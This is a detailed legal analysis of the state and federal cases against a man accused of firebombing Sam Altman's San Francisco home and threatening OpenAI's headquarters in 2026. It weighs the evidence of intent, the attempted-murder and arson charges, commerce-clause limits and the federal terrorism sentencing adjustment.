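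The claim that Moreno-Gama planned the attack for weeks is still plausible. In late January he told the journalist Andy Mills that nobody should kill Altman. If he meant it, he changed his mind at some point in the next ten weeks, and he could still have spent weeks planning. His lawyers do not seem to have disputed the preparations at the bail hearing. Courthouse News reported that they cited his mental illness, his clean record, his family's support and the fact that nobody was hurt.

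Judge Kenneth Wine, who kept Moreno-Gama in custody, cited the "lengthy" time Moreno-Gama had spent planning and preparing. Wine also said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". The poor result is only weak evidence against long planning, since a 20-year-old with no criminal history could prepare for weeks and still do it badly. Planning would not rule out mental illness either, because people with psychosis can sometimes carry out complicated plans based on false beliefs.

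### The search of the house in Spring

On the morning of 13 April, FBI agents searched Moreno-Gama's home in Spring, Texas. Fox News, which had a reporter outside, said the agents were executing a search warrant. The Associated Press reported that they stayed for several hours. FBI officials at first said only that the house might be connected to him, according to *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026).

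What the agents found is still not public. Villalobos's affidavit, signed on the day of the search, does not mention it. Federal agents have to give the court an inventory of what they seize, but courts often keep these papers sealed during an investigation. The prosecution's account in July, as Rodríguez reported it, relied on the surveillance video, what the guards said they heard and the document Moreno-Gama carried. Investigators had all of this evidence by the time of the search.

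On the day of the search, Cobo said the attack was planned, so he was probably relying on evidence that investigators already had. A month later, Trevisan went further and said it had been planned for weeks. That claim could have been based on a computer or bank statements from the house, but this is a guess.

### The woman who called the hotel

On 8 April a young woman called the San Francisco hotel and asked for a late checkout for Moreno-Gama. SFist reported in June that police records show officers were trying to identify her and that the call led them to consider whether he had been coordinating with someone. It also wrote that police think she "may be a co-conspirator".

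A request for a late checkout is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The caller could have been a friend, a relative or someone Moreno-Gama had met in the city, and she may not have known why he was there. But she seems to have known where he was staying and that he wanted to leave late. He went to Redding that day, so she may be able to explain the trip. She could be an important witness even if she did nothing wrong.

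Little else suggests an accomplice. The published images of both scenes show one attacker, and the document has one name on it. The state and federal charges announced in April do not include conspiracy, and prosecutors have said that Moreno-Gama prepared alone. Someone could have driven him across the city after the attack, but he did not need help to get there in time.

Police had not identified the woman when SFist reported on the search in June. No later report has named her or said that police cleared her, and Rodríguez's account of the July hearing does not mention her. An accomplice is still possible, but the telephone call is the only public evidence of one.

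### Altman and the other people on the list

The idea of a wider plot against AI executives rests mainly on the names and addresses in the document. The District Attorney calls them "a list of targets", but Villalobos does not call them targets or say what Moreno-Gama meant to do with them.

Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that he took any step against the other people on the list. The complaint and the District Attorney's announcement do not describe him going to another executive's home, watching or sending a threat to anyone else, or booking travel to another target. All the charges relate to Altman's house, OpenAI's headquarters or the things he allegedly had with him. The spare incendiary devices are not evidence of further targets either, since he took them to OpenAI.

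He may have intended the list for other people to use. He allegedly wrote about advocating for others to kill, and he appears to have emailed a version of the document to people at his former college. If he had wanted the addresses only for himself, he would have had no reason to put them in a text for others to read. His conduct at OpenAI also fits this reading, because he allegedly announced his plans in front of guards and cameras, which made his arrest very likely and gave him little chance of reaching anyone else.

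He may have hoped to attack more people himself. The days before 10 April are still unexplained, and he may have used them for preparations that investigators have not disclosed. The searches may also have turned up evidence about other targets. So far, the public evidence supports an attack aimed at Altman and his company, and an alleged call for others to attack the rest of the industry.

### The gunfire near Altman's home on 12 April

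Two days after the attack, a gunshot near Altman's home raised fears that someone else was targeting him. Officers went to Russian Hill at about 2:56 a.m. on Sunday 12 April after a report of possible shots, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). They learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence at about that time. Investigators said a passenger had fired a single round, according to SFist's *Two Arrested in Shooting Near Sam Altman's Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026).

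Police traced the car to a 25-year-old woman and arrested her and a 23-year-old man that day. They also seized three firearms from a residence nearby. These were separate from the gun the housekeeper found in Moreno-Gama's hotel room the same day.

News reports disagreed about whether the shot was connected to Altman. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) cited police for the claim that the shot hit the house, but added that it was unclear whether the two people had deliberately targeted it. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) called it the second security incident at the property in three days. The police statement does not name Altman or report that a bullet hit any building. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that there was no indication that anyone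 had targeted his home.

Police booked the two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, which fits OpenAI's account. In California, that offence means firing a gun in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill someone. Shooting at an inhabited house is a separate and more serious crime, and police would probably have chosen it if they had thought they could show the pair had aimed at the building. Police only booked the two, although Fox News wrote that police had "charged" them. It is unclear whether prosecutors ever charged them, or when they left custody.

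Police have not announced any link between the shooting and Moreno-Gama, who had been in custody since Friday morning. The department's special investigations unit worked on both cases, so its officers were in a good position to notice a link.

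## The California charges: attempted murder, arson and destructive devices

On 13 April District Attorney Jenkins announced eleven state charges against Moreno-Gama, eight for the attack on Altman's house and three for what he allegedly did at OpenAI's headquarters. Three of the house charges, which account for most of the prison time he could face, require prosecutors to prove that he intended to kill. The other eight charges concern fire, dangerous materials and threats, and do not require proof of that intent.

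The San Francisco District Attorney published the charges with their code sections but did not give a penalty for each. The penalties below come from the California Penal Code, which sets three possible terms for most felonies and lets the judge choose one.

| Charge | Penal Code section | Place | Possible penalty | Requires intent to kill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder of Altman | 664/187 | House | 5, 7 or 9 years, or life with the possibility of parole if premeditated | Yes |
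| Attempted murder of a security guard | 664/187 | House | 5, 7 or 9 years, or life with the possibility of parole if premeditated | Yes |
| Exploding or igniting a destructive device with intent to murder | 18745 | House | Life with the possibility of parole | Yes |
| Possessing a destructive device with intent to injure | 18740 | House | 3, 5 or 7 years | No |
| Possessing a destructive device in a public place | 18715(a) | House | 2, 4 or 6 years | No |
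| Arson of a gate | 451(d) | House | 16 months, 2 or 3 years | No |
| Attempted arson | 455(a) | House | 16 months, 2 or 3 years | No |
| Possessing an incendiary device | 453(a) | House | Up to 1 year in county jail, or 16 months, 2 or 3 years | No |
| Attempted arson of an occupied building | 455(a) | Headquarters | 16 months, 2 or 3 years | No |
| Possessing a flammable substance | 453(a) | Headquarters | Up to 1 year in county jail, or 16 months, 2 or 3 years | No |
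| Attempted criminal threats | 664/422 | Headquarters | Up to 18 months | No |

In California, "destructive device" is a legal category of explosive and incendiary weapons that includes Molotov cocktails. Jenkins charged completed arson only for the gate. Burning an inhabited house is a separate crime with a penalty of up to eight years in prison. She did not charge it, which suggests prosecutors do not think the house itself caught fire.

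No one has alleged a fire at the headquarters. California's law on attempted arson also covers acts that lead up to setting a fire, so bringing kerosene to the doors and trying to break them could be enough if Moreno-Gama meant to burn the building. Jenkins probably charged the threats as an attempt because the completed crime would require proof that the guards felt sustained fear.

Reports put the number of state charges at eight or eleven, and both counts fit the District Attorney's list. Courthouse News wrote in May that Moreno-Gama "faces eight state charges" over the attack on the house, and listed the three headquarters charges separately. The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) counted two charges of attempted murder "and nine other state charges", eleven in total.

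### The elements of attempted murder

Attempted murder in California requires that the defendant intended to kill and took a direct but unsuccessful step towards killing. The California Supreme Court restated both requirements in *People v. Canizales* (2019), in an opinion by Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye.

Attempted murder requires a stricter form of intent than murder. A person can commit murder without wanting anyone to die, if he knowingly disregards a danger to life and someone dies as a result. Justice Corrigan (2023) explained in *People v. Mumin* that attempted murder requires a specific intent to kill, so such disregard is not enough. Someone who throws a firebomb at a house without caring whether it kills the people inside could therefore be guilty of murder if one of them dies, but not of attempted murder if they all survive.

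Prosecutors should have little trouble proving the direct step. Buying kerosene and travelling to San Francisco might count only as preparation, but lighting a Molotov cocktail and throwing it at someone's home goes well beyond preparation. It does not matter that the device stopped at the gate, because attempted murder does not require the attack to succeed.

The attempted murder charge may not depend on whether Altman was at home. Newsday (2026) reported on 5 May that officials had not said where he was, while The Next Web wrote the same day, without giving a source, that he was in the house. In California, a person who tries to kill someone he wrongly believes to be present can still be guilty of attempted murder. Prosecutors would need to show that Moreno-Gama thought Altman was there, and the hour he chose supports that.

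### The evidence that he intended to kill Altman

Direct evidence of intent to kill is rare, Cantil-Sakauye wrote, and juries usually infer it from what a defendant said and did. This case is unusual because Moreno-Gama allegedly put his intent to kill Altman in writing in the document. According to KTVU, prosecutors said in court filings that he wrote it before he left Texas. If so, he had the idea of killing Altman at least several days before the attack.

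The rest of the evidence is more ambiguous. Throwing a firebomb at about 3:37 a.m. makes it more likely that people will be asleep and slow to escape, which supports an intent to kill, but an arsonist is also least likely to meet anyone at that hour. A lit Molotov cocktail can kill people in a house, but it is a less reliable weapon than the gun that prosecutors say he had brought to California.

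Moreno-Gama may have aimed at the house and missed, setting the gate on fire by mistake, or he may have aimed at the gate. The surveillance video should help a jury decide, since it may show where he stood and how hard he threw. The distance from the gate to the house also matters, because a fire far from the building would be unlikely to kill anyone inside, while one close to a wall could have spread. Prosecutors have not published that distance.

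His conduct afterwards also leaves it unclear whether he meant to kill Altman. He ran without waiting to see whether the fire had taken hold, and he allegedly still had incendiary devices when police arrested him. A person determined to kill Altman might have thrown more than one. But he may have been saving the others for OpenAI, where guards say that less than two hours later he threatened to kill anyone inside.

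A jury could reasonably find that he intended to kill Altman, mainly because of the document. Without it, the throw and the small fire would leave real doubt about his intent. His reasons for wanting Altman dead would not be a defence, because a person who kills to prevent what he sees as a greater harm still intends to kill. His lawyers could argue that he exaggerated in the document, or that psychosis affected what he intended.

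### The attempted murder of the guard

The second attempted murder count concerns a security guard at Altman's home, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). This count is much harder to prove than the first. Cantil-Sakauye wrote that a jury must examine intent separately for each alleged victim, so an intent to kill Altman does not carry over to the guard. In the passages made public, Moreno-Gama wrote about Altman and other people who run or fund AI companies but did not mention guards. Prosecutors have not said publicly that he knew one was there.

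California courts allow one way to connect the two victims, the "kill zone" theory. If a man puts a bomb on a plane to kill one passenger, a jury can infer that he intended to kill everyone aboard, because killing them all was his way of making sure his target died.

Some courts had applied the theory much more broadly. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, cites a 2008 appeals court ruling that extended it to anyone whose death was a "natural and probable consequence" of the attack. Under that ruling, almost anyone who shot towards a crowd could be guilty of attempting to murder everyone in it.

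The California Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Canizales*. A gang member at a street party in Rialto had fired five shots at a rival from at least 100 feet away, missing him and another man nearby but killing a bystander. The court reversed the convictions for attempting to murder the other man because five shots down a wide street did not show a plan to kill everyone around the rival.

Cantil-Sakauye set two conditions for using the theory. First, the only reasonable inference from the attack must be that the defendant meant to kill everyone in an area around his main target to make sure the target died. Second, the other alleged victim must have been inside that area. She expected few cases to qualify, and she stressed that putting bystanders in danger is not enough.

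The court applied these limits again in *Mumin*. A man hiding from police in San Diego fired three shots as a detective opened a door, while a second detective stood at least 25 feet from the first. Corrigan accepted that the shots endangered the second detective, but the court reversed the conviction for his attempted murder because the evidence did not support a kill zone.

Prosecutors could point out that people asleep in a house at night, unlike people on an open street, have limited ways out, and that a serious fire could kill all of them. Cantil-Sakauye treated both the type of weapon and the victims' ability to escape as relevant, and earlier rulings gave an explosive device as an example of a weapon that can create a kill zone.

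The example, however, was a device "devastating enough to kill everyone in the group". Moreno-Gama allegedly threw one Molotov cocktail from outside, and it caused a small fire on a gate. Corrigan wrote that a jury must judge the force a defendant used, without speculating about what he might have done next, so the devices Moreno-Gama did not throw would do little to support the theory. A jury could also reasonably conclude that he wanted to kill Altman and gave no thought to anyone else, and that alone would defeat the theory. If Altman was away, the theory would be even harder to apply, because the zone has to surround the main target.

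### The theory prosecutors seem to be using

The District Attorney alleges that Moreno-Gama intended to murder Altman "and anyone in the house at the time", and Trevisan told the bail hearing that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill "them". Both statements suggest prosecutors will argue that he directly intended to kill everyone in the house, whether or not those deaths would help him kill Altman. Prosecutors do not appear to have mentioned a kill zone in public.

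The law allows that argument. Corrigan wrote that a jury might find that an attacker separately intended to kill each person within range of an explosion or gunfire. She distinguished this from the kill zone theory. A terrorist who bombs an airliner to kill as many people as possible need not have a particular passenger in mind. One act can also support two counts. In an earlier case, the court upheld two attempted murder convictions against a man who fired one bullet at close range at a woman in a car and the baby directly behind her.

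This theory avoids the strict conditions in *Canizales*, but prosecutors still have to prove the intent. Their best evidence is probably the alleged threat at OpenAI to "kill anyone inside", since it suggests that Moreno-Gama was willing to kill strangers. But he allegedly made it more than an hour later, about another building. The location of the guard at Altman's home also matters, because an intent to kill "anyone in the house" might not cover someone standing outside it. The public filings do not say whether the guard was indoors.

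Some official statements describe danger to the guard, which is easier to show than intent to kill him. Jenkins called the attack "an extreme danger to those around" Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). That would support a murder charge if the guard had died, but attempted murder requires intent to kill. The Associated Press reported that Jenkins alleges Moreno-Gama tried to kill both Altman and the guard. On the public evidence, the attempted murder charge involving the guard is the weakest of the three charges that require intent to kill.

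### What could lead to a life sentence

Attempted murder without premeditation carries at most nine years for each count. If prosecutors prove that the attempt was "willful, deliberate and premeditated", the sentence becomes life with the possibility of parole. Premeditation means the defendant considered the killing and decided on it beforehand. This can happen quickly, so prosecutors do not have to prove weeks of planning.

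Prosecutors must, however, allege premeditation in the charging papers, and the jury must find the allegation true. The District Attorney's announcement does not list that allegation, though Jenkins used the law's exact words when she described the attack to reporters. Prosecutors have probably made it, since the journey, the kerosene and the document would all help prove premeditation.

The dispute over premeditation matters less because the charge of igniting a destructive device with intent to murder carries life with the possibility of parole even if the defendant did not premeditate. If a jury decided that Moreno-Gama intended to kill Altman but acted on impulse, the attempted murder count would bring at most nine years, but the device charge could still bring a life sentence. It could also do so if the jury acquitted him of trying to kill the guard.

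Jenkins said the state charges carry 19 years to life, ABC News reported. She does not seem to have explained the 19-year figure. In California, a prisoner with this type of life sentence can normally seek parole after seven years, so two consecutive sentences would require 14. The other five years could come from other charges, or from the allegation that Moreno-Gama personally used an incendiary device in both attempted murders, which can add time to each sentence.

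A judge could not add together the penalties for all eleven charges. California law generally allows only one punishment for a single act, even if the act breaks several laws, but it makes an exception for violent crimes against more than one person. Most of the house charges concern the same device, so several of the lesser ones might add nothing to the sentence. A conviction on the guard count could lengthen the sentence considerably because that count involves a second victim.

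### The defence's case that prosecutors overcharged him

After Moreno-Gama's first court appearance, Ward said the case was "clearly overcharged" and was "a property crime at best". She said prosecutors had turned "a vandalism case" into one that could lead to life in prison, Bloomberg Government reported. She pointed out that the attack injured no one and that the visible damage was to a gate.

Several facts support her. OpenAI's security team told employees in a message quoted by Mission Local that there was "only minimal damage". Moreno-Gama threw one device and left, and he had apparently left the gun in his hotel room. The defence can argue that a person who had a gun available and had come to kill Altman would have done more than set fire to the top of a gate.

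If the evidence shows only that Moreno-Gama wanted to frighten Altman or burn his property, and recklessly endangered the people inside, he is not guilty of attempted murder. If the jury finds both that explanation and an intent to kill reasonable, it must choose the one that favours him.

His lawyers also say Altman's wealth influenced the charges. Ward accused prosecutors of trying "to gain support of a billionaire and to get political points". At the bail hearing, Nuha Abusamra, the other public defender on the case, asked whether the court would see the same treatment if the alleged victim were "a normal member of the public". She urged the judge to give the lack of injuries the same weight it would have in any other case.

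### The prosecution's reply

Trevisan told the court it was "frankly luck" that Moreno-Gama did not injure or kill anyone. She is right that a lack of injuries does not show a lack of intent, since attempted murder requires no injury. But her remark mainly concerns how dangerous the attack was. Luck can also prevent deaths when an arsonist is reckless and does not intend to kill, so prosecutors still need the document to show what Moreno-Gama intended.

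Trevisan's alternative suggestion, that Moreno-Gama wanted to "flush them out" and kill them as they left, could weaken her case. If he meant the fire only to drive people outside, he did not intend it to kill them, and there is little evidence that he was waiting with another weapon.

Jenkins responded to the accusation of favouritism by saying it would not matter whether the victim was "a billionaire or a CEO or any average San Franciscan". The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* also quotes her as saying that all victims deserve justice "regardless of a victim's status". Trevisan called the accusation "offensive and untrue" and said that few people throw Molotov cocktails at homes in San Francisco.

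If such attacks are rare, there are few similar cases, and neither side has publicly cited one. Altman's fame probably affected how much attention the case received, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the attempted murder charge concerning him. Most prosecutors would consider that charge if a suspect had thrown a firebomb at someone's home while carrying a text about killing that person.

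Ward's complaint is stronger for the count involving the guard, where prosecutors have made little evidence of intent public. She can also object that eight charges arise from one attack on one house. Prosecutors often file overlapping charges so that a jury can convict on a lesser one if it rejects the most serious. The limit on multiple punishments reduces the effect on the sentence, but a long list of charges can still pressure a defendant to accept a plea bargain.

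Throwing a lit Molotov cocktail at an occupied home is a serious felony in California even if the thrower does not intend to kill anyone. "Vandalism" is therefore too mild a term, even if the jury accepts the defence's account of Moreno-Gama's intent.

### If a jury found no intent to kill

In that case, the two attempted murder counts and the charge of igniting a device with intent to murder would fail. The other five house charges and all three headquarters charges could still lead to convictions if prosecutors proved what each one requires.

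The most serious of those eight is possessing a destructive device with intent to injure, which carries up to seven years. The District Attorney describes the intent as one to injure "a victim", but the law also covers intent to terrify someone or wrongfully damage property. If prosecutors include those alternatives in the charging papers, a jury that believed Moreno-Gama only wanted to burn a gate could still convict him of this charge.

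To prove possession of a destructive device in a public place, prosecutors would have to show that Moreno-Gama recklessly or maliciously had the device on a street, near a home or in a similar place. The arson charges require proof that he maliciously burned something or tried to, and the charge of possessing an incendiary device requires proof that he intended to start a fire with it. The video and the burned gate would be strong evidence for all of these charges if the jury was satisfied that he was the man at the house.

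For the two fire charges at OpenAI, prosecutors would have to show that Moreno-Gama meant to set fire to the building. The kerosene, the blows to the doors and the dispatcher's report of a threat to burn it down all support that. The charge of attempted criminal threats depends more on the guards' accounts, because they heard what he said.

Convictions on all eight charges could lead to roughly eight or nine years in prison if the judge chose the longest main term and made the sentences for the headquarters charges consecutive. This estimate excludes any additional allegations. Probation would be unlikely even for a defendant with no criminal record, because California law bars it for people convicted of the destructive device charges.

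## The federal charges and the question of domestic terrorism

The federal case is narrower than the state one. On 13 April, US Attorney Missakian's office charged Moreno-Gama with two crimes, neither of which requires proof that he meant to kill anyone. Federal law has no general crime of trying to murder a private citizen. The office alleged that he came to San Francisco to kill Altman, but in the federal case that allegation would matter mainly at sentencing.

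The first count has a limit that probably excludes Altman's house, so prosecutors may have to rely on what happened at OpenAI's headquarters. A conviction on that count could bring a much longer sentence if a judge found that Moreno-Gama was trying to coerce the government. Plenty of public evidence indicates that he was hostile to AI companies, but very little indicates that he had an aim involving government.

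### The two counts

| Charge | Statute | Penalty | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted destruction of property by fire or explosive | 18 U.S.C. 844(i) | 5 to 20 years | He tried to damage property by fire or explosive, and the property was used in interstate commerce |
| Possession of an unregistered firearm | 26 U.S.C. 5861(d) | Up to 10 years | He knowingly had a destructive device that was not registered to him |

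The first count carries a minimum sentence of five years in prison, and a judge normally cannot go below it, even for a 20-year-old with no criminal record. Ward calls the attack a property crime, and the minimum applies to federal property crimes of this kind. If the fire had injured someone, the range would have been 7 to 40 years.

Prosecutors charged the first count as an attempt, although Villalobos states that the device set fire to the top of a gate. They may have been thinking of the headquarters, where nothing burned, or they may have doubted that the gate of a private home meets the commerce requirement. To prove an attempt, they must show that Moreno-Gama intended to damage the property by fire and took a substantial step toward doing so, but they do not have to show that anything exploded.

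### How a Molotov cocktail becomes a "firearm"

The second count does not depend on a gun. Villalobos reaches the word "firearm" through three provisions of the federal tax code:

1. Section 5861(d) makes it a crime to possess a "firearm" that is not registered to the person who has it.
2. Section 5845(a) lists the weapons that count as firearms, and one of them is "a destructive device".
3. Section 5845(f) defines a destructive device to include explosive and incendiary bombs, grenades and similar devices.

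Federal courts have long treated Molotov cocktails as destructive devices. An ordinary pistol does not count as one, so the gun from Moreno-Gama's hotel room is probably irrelevant.

These rules are in the tax code because Congress first passed them in 1934 as a tax on weapons that gangsters used, such as machine guns. Congress added destructive devices in 1968. Under Supreme Court rulings, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew what kind of object he had, but not that he knew he had to register it.

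This is probably the easiest charge in either case to prove. Police say they took incendiary devices from Moreno-Gama when they arrested him, and the federal firearms bureau confirmed that he had nothing registered. Prosecutors could rely on those devices, the one thrown at the house, or both. A defence lawyer could still question whether the recovered items were complete devices, since Villalobos does not describe them. The jug of kerosene would not count by itself.

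### The interstate commerce limit

States normally prosecute arson. Congress can punish it under section 844(i) only because the section is limited to property "used in interstate or foreign commerce" or in an activity that affects such commerce. The Supreme Court decided how that limit applies to private homes in *Jones v. United States* (2000), which also involved a Molotov cocktail.

Dewey Jones threw a Molotov cocktail through a window of his cousin's house in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in 1998. The fire badly damaged the house but hurt no one. Federal prosecutors argued that the cousin "used" the house in interstate commerce because he had a mortgage from a lender in Oklahoma, insurance from a company in Wisconsin and natural gas from outside Indiana.

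The court unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Ginsburg wrote that "used" means active use for a commercial purpose, so a passive connection to commerce is not enough. Almost every house has a mortgage, insurance or a gas supply, so the government's reading would have made almost every arson a federal crime. Ginsburg told courts to ask first what function a building serves, and then whether that function affects interstate commerce. An owner-occupied home with no commercial use therefore falls outside the section. A rented building is covered, because the court had held in 1985 that renting out an apartment building is a commercial activity.

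### The house and the headquarters under *Jones*

On the public facts, Altman's house looks much like the one in *Jones*. In the affidavit, Villalobos states that Altman owns both neighbouring houses but describes no business use of either. The only statement about commerce is that OpenAI "operates in interstate and foreign commerce", and Altman's job and wealth do not turn his home into commercial property.

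Prosecutors could overcome the problem with more facts. The burned gate belongs to the second house, and it is unclear how Altman uses that building. If he rented it out or used it mainly as an office, the section might cover it. Some lower courts have accepted cases in which an owner ran a substantial business from home. Taking work calls there or having guards paid by a company would be a much weaker connection.

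The headquarters easily meets the commerce requirement, but prosecutors still have to prove that Moreno-Gama attempted to burn it. Villalobos does not allege that he lit anything there, but the kerosene, the blows to the doors and the threat that guards reported could easily persuade a jury that he had taken a substantial step towards setting the building on fire.

The first federal count may therefore depend on the second site, where Moreno-Gama threatened to start a fire but did not. The video from the house would still help prosecutors, because a man who had thrown a firebomb 83 minutes earlier was unlikely to be bluffing.

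Neither side appears to have raised *Jones* in public. The complaint does not specify which property the first count covers, so the defence may have had little to challenge so far. An indictment would normally identify the property, and the defence could then ask a judge to dismiss any part that relied on the house. Even if the judge agreed, prosecutors could still pursue the first count over the headquarters, as well as the firearm count, which has no commerce requirement because it rests on Congress's power to tax.

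### Whether a grand jury has indicted him

It is unclear whether a grand jury has indicted Moreno-Gama. Federal prosecutors generally have 30 days from an arrest on federal charges to obtain an indictment, but a judge can extend the deadline, often with the defence's agreement. A magistrate judge scheduled a federal preliminary hearing for 12 May, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. An indictment before that date would have made the hearing unnecessary.

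No news report seems to have mentioned an indictment or a change to the two federal charges. In July, Rodríguez wrote only that Moreno-Gama faced both federal and local charges. Reporters have followed the state case more closely, so they could have missed a routine federal filing.

If a grand jury indicts Moreno-Gama, the charges could differ from those in the complaint. That happened to Casey Goonan, whom the same office prosecuted for a series of firebombings in and around Berkeley in 2024. The complaint against Goonan contained one arson charge. Four weeks later a grand jury indicted Goonan on two counts of arson and one of possessing an unregistered firearm, KQED reported.

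The additional charge with the greatest effect would be using a destructive device during a "crime of violence", which carries at least 30 years in prison. Prosecutors brought that charge against Jones in 1998. Some federal appeals courts have since held that arson under section 844(i) is not a crime of violence, because a person can commit it by burning his own property. Those rulings may be why prosecutors left the charge out of the complaint against Moreno-Gama.

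### What domestic terrorism means in federal law

Missakian said on 13 April that "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama acted "to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials", his office would "treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". He does not appear to have said since then that investigators have found such evidence. Villalobos investigates domestic terrorism for the FBI, but the affidavit does not apply the term to Moreno-Gama.

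Federal law defines domestic terrorism in section 2331(5) of the criminal code. The act must be dangerous to human life, break federal or state criminal law and take place mainly in the United States. It must also appear intended to do at least one of three things:

- intimidate or coerce a civilian population
- influence government policy by intimidation or coercion
- affect the conduct of a government by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

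Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime, so a prosecutor who uses the term has not added a charge. The FBI can rely on the definition to open certain investigations and use certain powers.

Even by the defence's account, throwing a lit firebomb at a home where people are sleeping is dangerous to human life, so any dispute would be about the attack's purpose. Missakian mentioned only aims directed at government and other officials, although intending to coerce civilians would also meet the definition. He may have chosen the narrower wording because the rule that lengthens sentences for terrorism applies only if the crime's aim involves government.

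### The sentencing adjustment

Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which set a range in months based on the seriousness of the crime (the offence level) and the defendant's criminal history (a category from I to VI). Judges must calculate the range but do not have to follow it.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's terrorism adjustment, *U.S.S.G. §3A1.4*, applies when a felony "involved, or was intended to promote, a federal crime of terrorism". It adds 12 offense levels, sets a minimum offense level of 32 and puts the defendant in criminal history category VI, the highest, even if he has no criminal record.

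The definition of a federal crime of terrorism is narrower than that of domestic terrorism. The offence must be on a list in section 2332b(g)(5), and the offender must have aimed to frighten or force a government into acting differently, or to punish it for something it had done. Section 844(i) is on the list but possession of an unregistered firearm is not, so prosecutors would find it much harder to justify the adjustment if the section 844(i) count failed.

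The rough figures below show how much difference this makes. They assume that Moreno-Gama pleaded guilty to the first count alone and received the usual three-level reduction for doing so. They also assume a starting level of 24, which applies to an attempt to burn a home or to an arson that knowingly puts people in serious danger.

| What the judge finds | Offence level | History category | Approximate range |
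|---|---|---|---|
| Neither intent to kill nor a terrorist aim | 21 | I | 60 months, the legal minimum |
| Premeditated intent to kill | 30 | I | 97 to 121 months |
| An aim to coerce or retaliate against government | 33 | VI | 235 to 240 months |
| Both | 42 | VI | 240 months, the legal maximum |

A finding about government could therefore raise the recommended sentence from 5 years to almost 20, adding more than a finding that he had planned to kill Altman would. At sentencing, a judge would decide without a jury whether each finding was more likely true than not.

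### Whether an attack on a private company fits

An attack on private property can qualify for the adjustment because the test concerns what the offender wanted government to do, not who owned the target. For example, a person might burn a company's building to force a legislature to ban the company's product. Prosecutors would have to show that Moreno-Gama had a similar aim.

Very little in the public record suggests that Moreno-Gama aimed to influence a government. In the passages Villalobos quotes, he makes no demand of any government, and the people he addresses or lists apparently all run or fund AI companies. He seems to have wanted to stop the people building AI, either by killing them or by frightening them into giving up.

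Prosecutors could answer that nobody can stop AI development everywhere without government action, so he must have hoped to force politicians to respond. They could also point to his time in the forum of PauseAI, which lobbies governments. But many people want a law changed and commit no crime to change it, and his forum membership does not show what he meant the attack to achieve. The unpublished parts of the document, or messages on his devices, could contain better evidence.

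Appeals courts have been inconsistent about how close the link to government must be. The statute refers specifically to government, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has enforced that requirement. However, in a passage that prosecutors quoted in Goonan's case, the court described the adjustment as applying to people who intended "to influence the conduct of others". Read alone, that would cover an attempt to scare AI companies.

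Amer Alhaggagi, an Oakland man, opened social media accounts for the Islamic State. The trial judge applied the terrorism adjustment to his sentence, citing his talk of bombings with an informant and an undercover agent. A divided Ninth Circuit panel vacated the sentence of more than 15 years, Courthouse News reported. The majority required proof that he had committed the crime itself, opening the accounts, to influence or retaliate against a government. By the same reasoning, general statements by Moreno-Gama about politics would not justify the adjustment unless prosecutors could connect them to the attack.

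The best precedent for prosecutors may be the case of Jessica Reznicek, who sabotaged the privately owned Dakota Access oil pipeline. A federal judge in Iowa applied the adjustment and sentenced her to eight years. The appeals court upheld the sentence in 2022 without deciding whether the adjustment was correct, because the judge had said she would have imposed the same term without it. *New Canaries, Old Coal Mines* (Benlloch, 2026) treats the case as an example of the adjustment's "creeping expansion". Reznicek's crime was also more closely connected to government than an attack on Altman is, since public agencies had approved the pipeline and she had campaigned against their decisions.

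An intention to coerce civilians would fit the evidence better. The title "Your Last Warning", the list of addresses and the alleged call for others to kill could all support a claim that Moreno-Gama wanted to terrorise everyone who runs or funds an AI company. But several dozen executives and investors might not count as a "civilian population".

A New York judge faced a similar question in the case of Luigi Mangione, whom Moreno-Gama had mentioned to journalists. In September 2025 the judge dismissed state terrorism charges over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. New York's law uses almost the same words as the federal definition, and the judge found that hostility to an insurer and its industry did not show intent to intimidate a civilian population. The ruling does not bind federal courts. Prosecutors could also argue that Moreno-Gama's case is different because he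 allegedly urged other people to attack and gave them names and addresses.

A finding that Moreno-Gama wanted to coerce civilians would not trigger the adjustment. Guidance from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2012) instead allowed an "upward departure" for such a motive, meaning a sentence above the normal range but no higher than the top of the range the adjustment would have produced. The Commission removed departures from its manual in November 2025, but described the change as "outcome neutral" in *Appendix B Part III*. Judges can still go above the range because of a defendant's motive, so a long sentence would be possible without a finding that his motive involved government.

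### The sentence in the Goonan case

Goonan's case shows how the adjustment can affect a defendant with no previous convictions. In the early hours of 1 June 2024, Goonan set fire to a University of California police car by lighting six Molotov cocktails under it. Ten days later, Goonan threw rocks at a window of the federal building in Oakland, planning to throw lit Molotov cocktails inside. When officers interrupted, Goonan lit the Molotov cocktails in a planter beside the building and fled. There were also several fires on the Berkeley campus that month.

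After the attacks, Goonan stated the motive in anonymous posts online, claiming responsibility and calling on others to join in. In one, Goonan demanded that the University of California, a state institution, "divest from Israel or face our wrath". In another, Goonan described the attack on the federal building as retaliation for the removal of a protest camp at a federal courthouse.

Goonan pleaded guilty in January 2025 to one count under section 844(i), the same section as the first count against Moreno-Gama. According to *East Bay Arsonist Admits To Attempting To Firebomb Oakland Federal Building*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Goonan also admitted trying to coerce governments and retaliate against them, and agreed that the adjustment should apply. Prosecutors therefore never had to prove his motive at a contested hearing.

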